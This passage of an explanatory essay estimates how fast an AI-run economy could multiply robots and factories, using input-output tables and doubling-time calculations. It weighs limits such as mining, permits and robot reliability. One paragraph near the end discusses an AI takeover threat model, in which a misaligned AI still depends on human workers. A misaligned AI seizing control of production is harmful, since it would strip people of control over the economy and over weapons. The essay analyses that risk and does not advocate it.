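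- **From the value of factories.** American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output went into new equipment, the stock would take about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
- **From the cost of a robot.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's speed, could do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI planning brings it back down to about one.

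Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The note's main estimate is that the first doubling would take about a year, but its appendix gives "a few years".

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of output. If robots followed the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number.

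The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of objects. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller things can copy themselves faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest doubling time for robots is days or weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can multiply quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, whereas robots would have to build the factories that make their chips.

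### How a table of purchases gives a growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the second stage in more detail. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry has.

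A much smaller economy shows how to calculate a growth rate from such a table. Suppose it has 100 machines and no workers. In a year, one machine can either make 20 tonnes of steel or use 20 tonnes to build two new machines. One machine in ten wears out each year.

The economy grows fastest when half the machines make steel and half build new machines. Fifty machines make 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the other 50 use it to build 100 new machines. Ten old ones wear out, so the economy starts the next year with 190 machines. At that rate it grows 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. If people took half of the new machines for their own use, only 140 would be left, and doubling would take about two years.

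Real tables need an equation for each of the 402 industries. Each industry's output has to cover what all the industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. The new equipment equals the growth rate times the equipment that the industries already hold. The answer is the highest growth rate at which all the equations can balance. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that rate.

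Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people took half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers.

His calculation assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) but no new production technology. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to this. Even if AGI arrived today, total output would take several years to double, because the economy has few autonomous robots and would need more machine tools to build them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

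Binder's result is close to Forethought's, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and both estimates rely on American data about output and equipment. If robots turned out to need much more repair than people expect, both estimates would be too optimistic.

### From a thousand robots to a billion

Growing from 1,000 robots to 1 billion means multiplying their number by a million. That takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

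| Time for each doubling | 1,000 to 1 million robots | 1,000 to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, as for industrial robots now | 80 years | 160 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years | 5.9 years |

The last row uses the learning rate of the whole economy. The first million robots take more than five years, and the other 999 million take less than seven months. A government that waited for the first million would have ten years to respond if the doubling time stayed at one year, but less than seven months if growth accelerated like this. Growth couldn't keep accelerating this way, because the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Shortages of land, energy or materials would slow it down first.

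Slower growth could still change the balance of military power. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. Growth would help medicine production less directly, because more machines could make more tablets but would not shorten a two-year test of how long a tablet keeps.

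### Mines, power stations and permits

Mining might limit this growth, but Binder argues that minerals are plentiful and that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. If the cost rose tenfold, mining would still take only about a tenth of output. This argument addresses cost better than time. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, partly because of surveys and permits, and robots can't shorten delays caused by court cases.

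Oil would run short first, after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder calculates that an economy without fossil fuels could still double in about two years, using solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Nuclear plants also need licences, so this growth again depends on how quickly governments act.

He expects regulation to slow the explosion but not prevent it. If one country banned the robots, he argues, another would allow them and become much richer. His argument is persuasive over several decades. It is weaker at the start, because a country that wanted robots would still need chips and machine tools from the few countries that make them, and those countries could refuse to sell.

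### Unreliable robots and unfinished automation

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote work already requires spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. This is good evidence that the hardware can do skilled work, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the human operator. Many humanoid robots still need one.

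Poor reliability also means robots take longer to pay for themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot as slow as the ones at ZhaoFeng, which work at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed, would need about 15 weeks. If it also worked only 70 hours a year, it would need more than 35 years. The last figure is not a forecast, because pilot projects start slowly, but quick payback depends on robots that can work almost without stopping.

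Some jobs may remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19 tasks. Those people would need the right skills and would have to be in the right place, but the basic point seems sound.

Production could grow rapidly while still depending on people, but the takeover argument needs production that can run without them. An economy in which people did the last 5% of the work could make 20 times as many drones and still stop if those people refused to work. An industrial explosion could therefore begin well before an AI could do without people. It might give a government an enormous arsenal while a misaligned AI still needed human electricians.

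### What the next stage would look like

At the end of 2026, factories have at most begun the first stage. Software writes instructions for technicians, and in a few laboratories AI chooses experiments while people stock the machines. There is no good evidence yet of the large gains that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour. A clear sign would be several ordinary plants doubling or tripling their output with the same equipment and about the same number of workers after an AI began directing the staff.

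The second stage exists only in small pieces, such as FANUC's machining cells. Bank of America expects shipments of humanoid robots to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to The Straits Times, doubling about every 13 months. That growth would not show that the second stage had arrived, because people could still be building and repairing every robot, as they did with smartphones when sales grew quickly.

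A better measure is the total human work needed to make each new robot, from mining onwards. If that fell towards zero while output rose, the second stage would be close. An earlier sign would be a group of factories that made robots, including their motors, gears and chips, and ran for a year without people repairing them on site. FANUC's 720 hours are about a month and cover only the machining.
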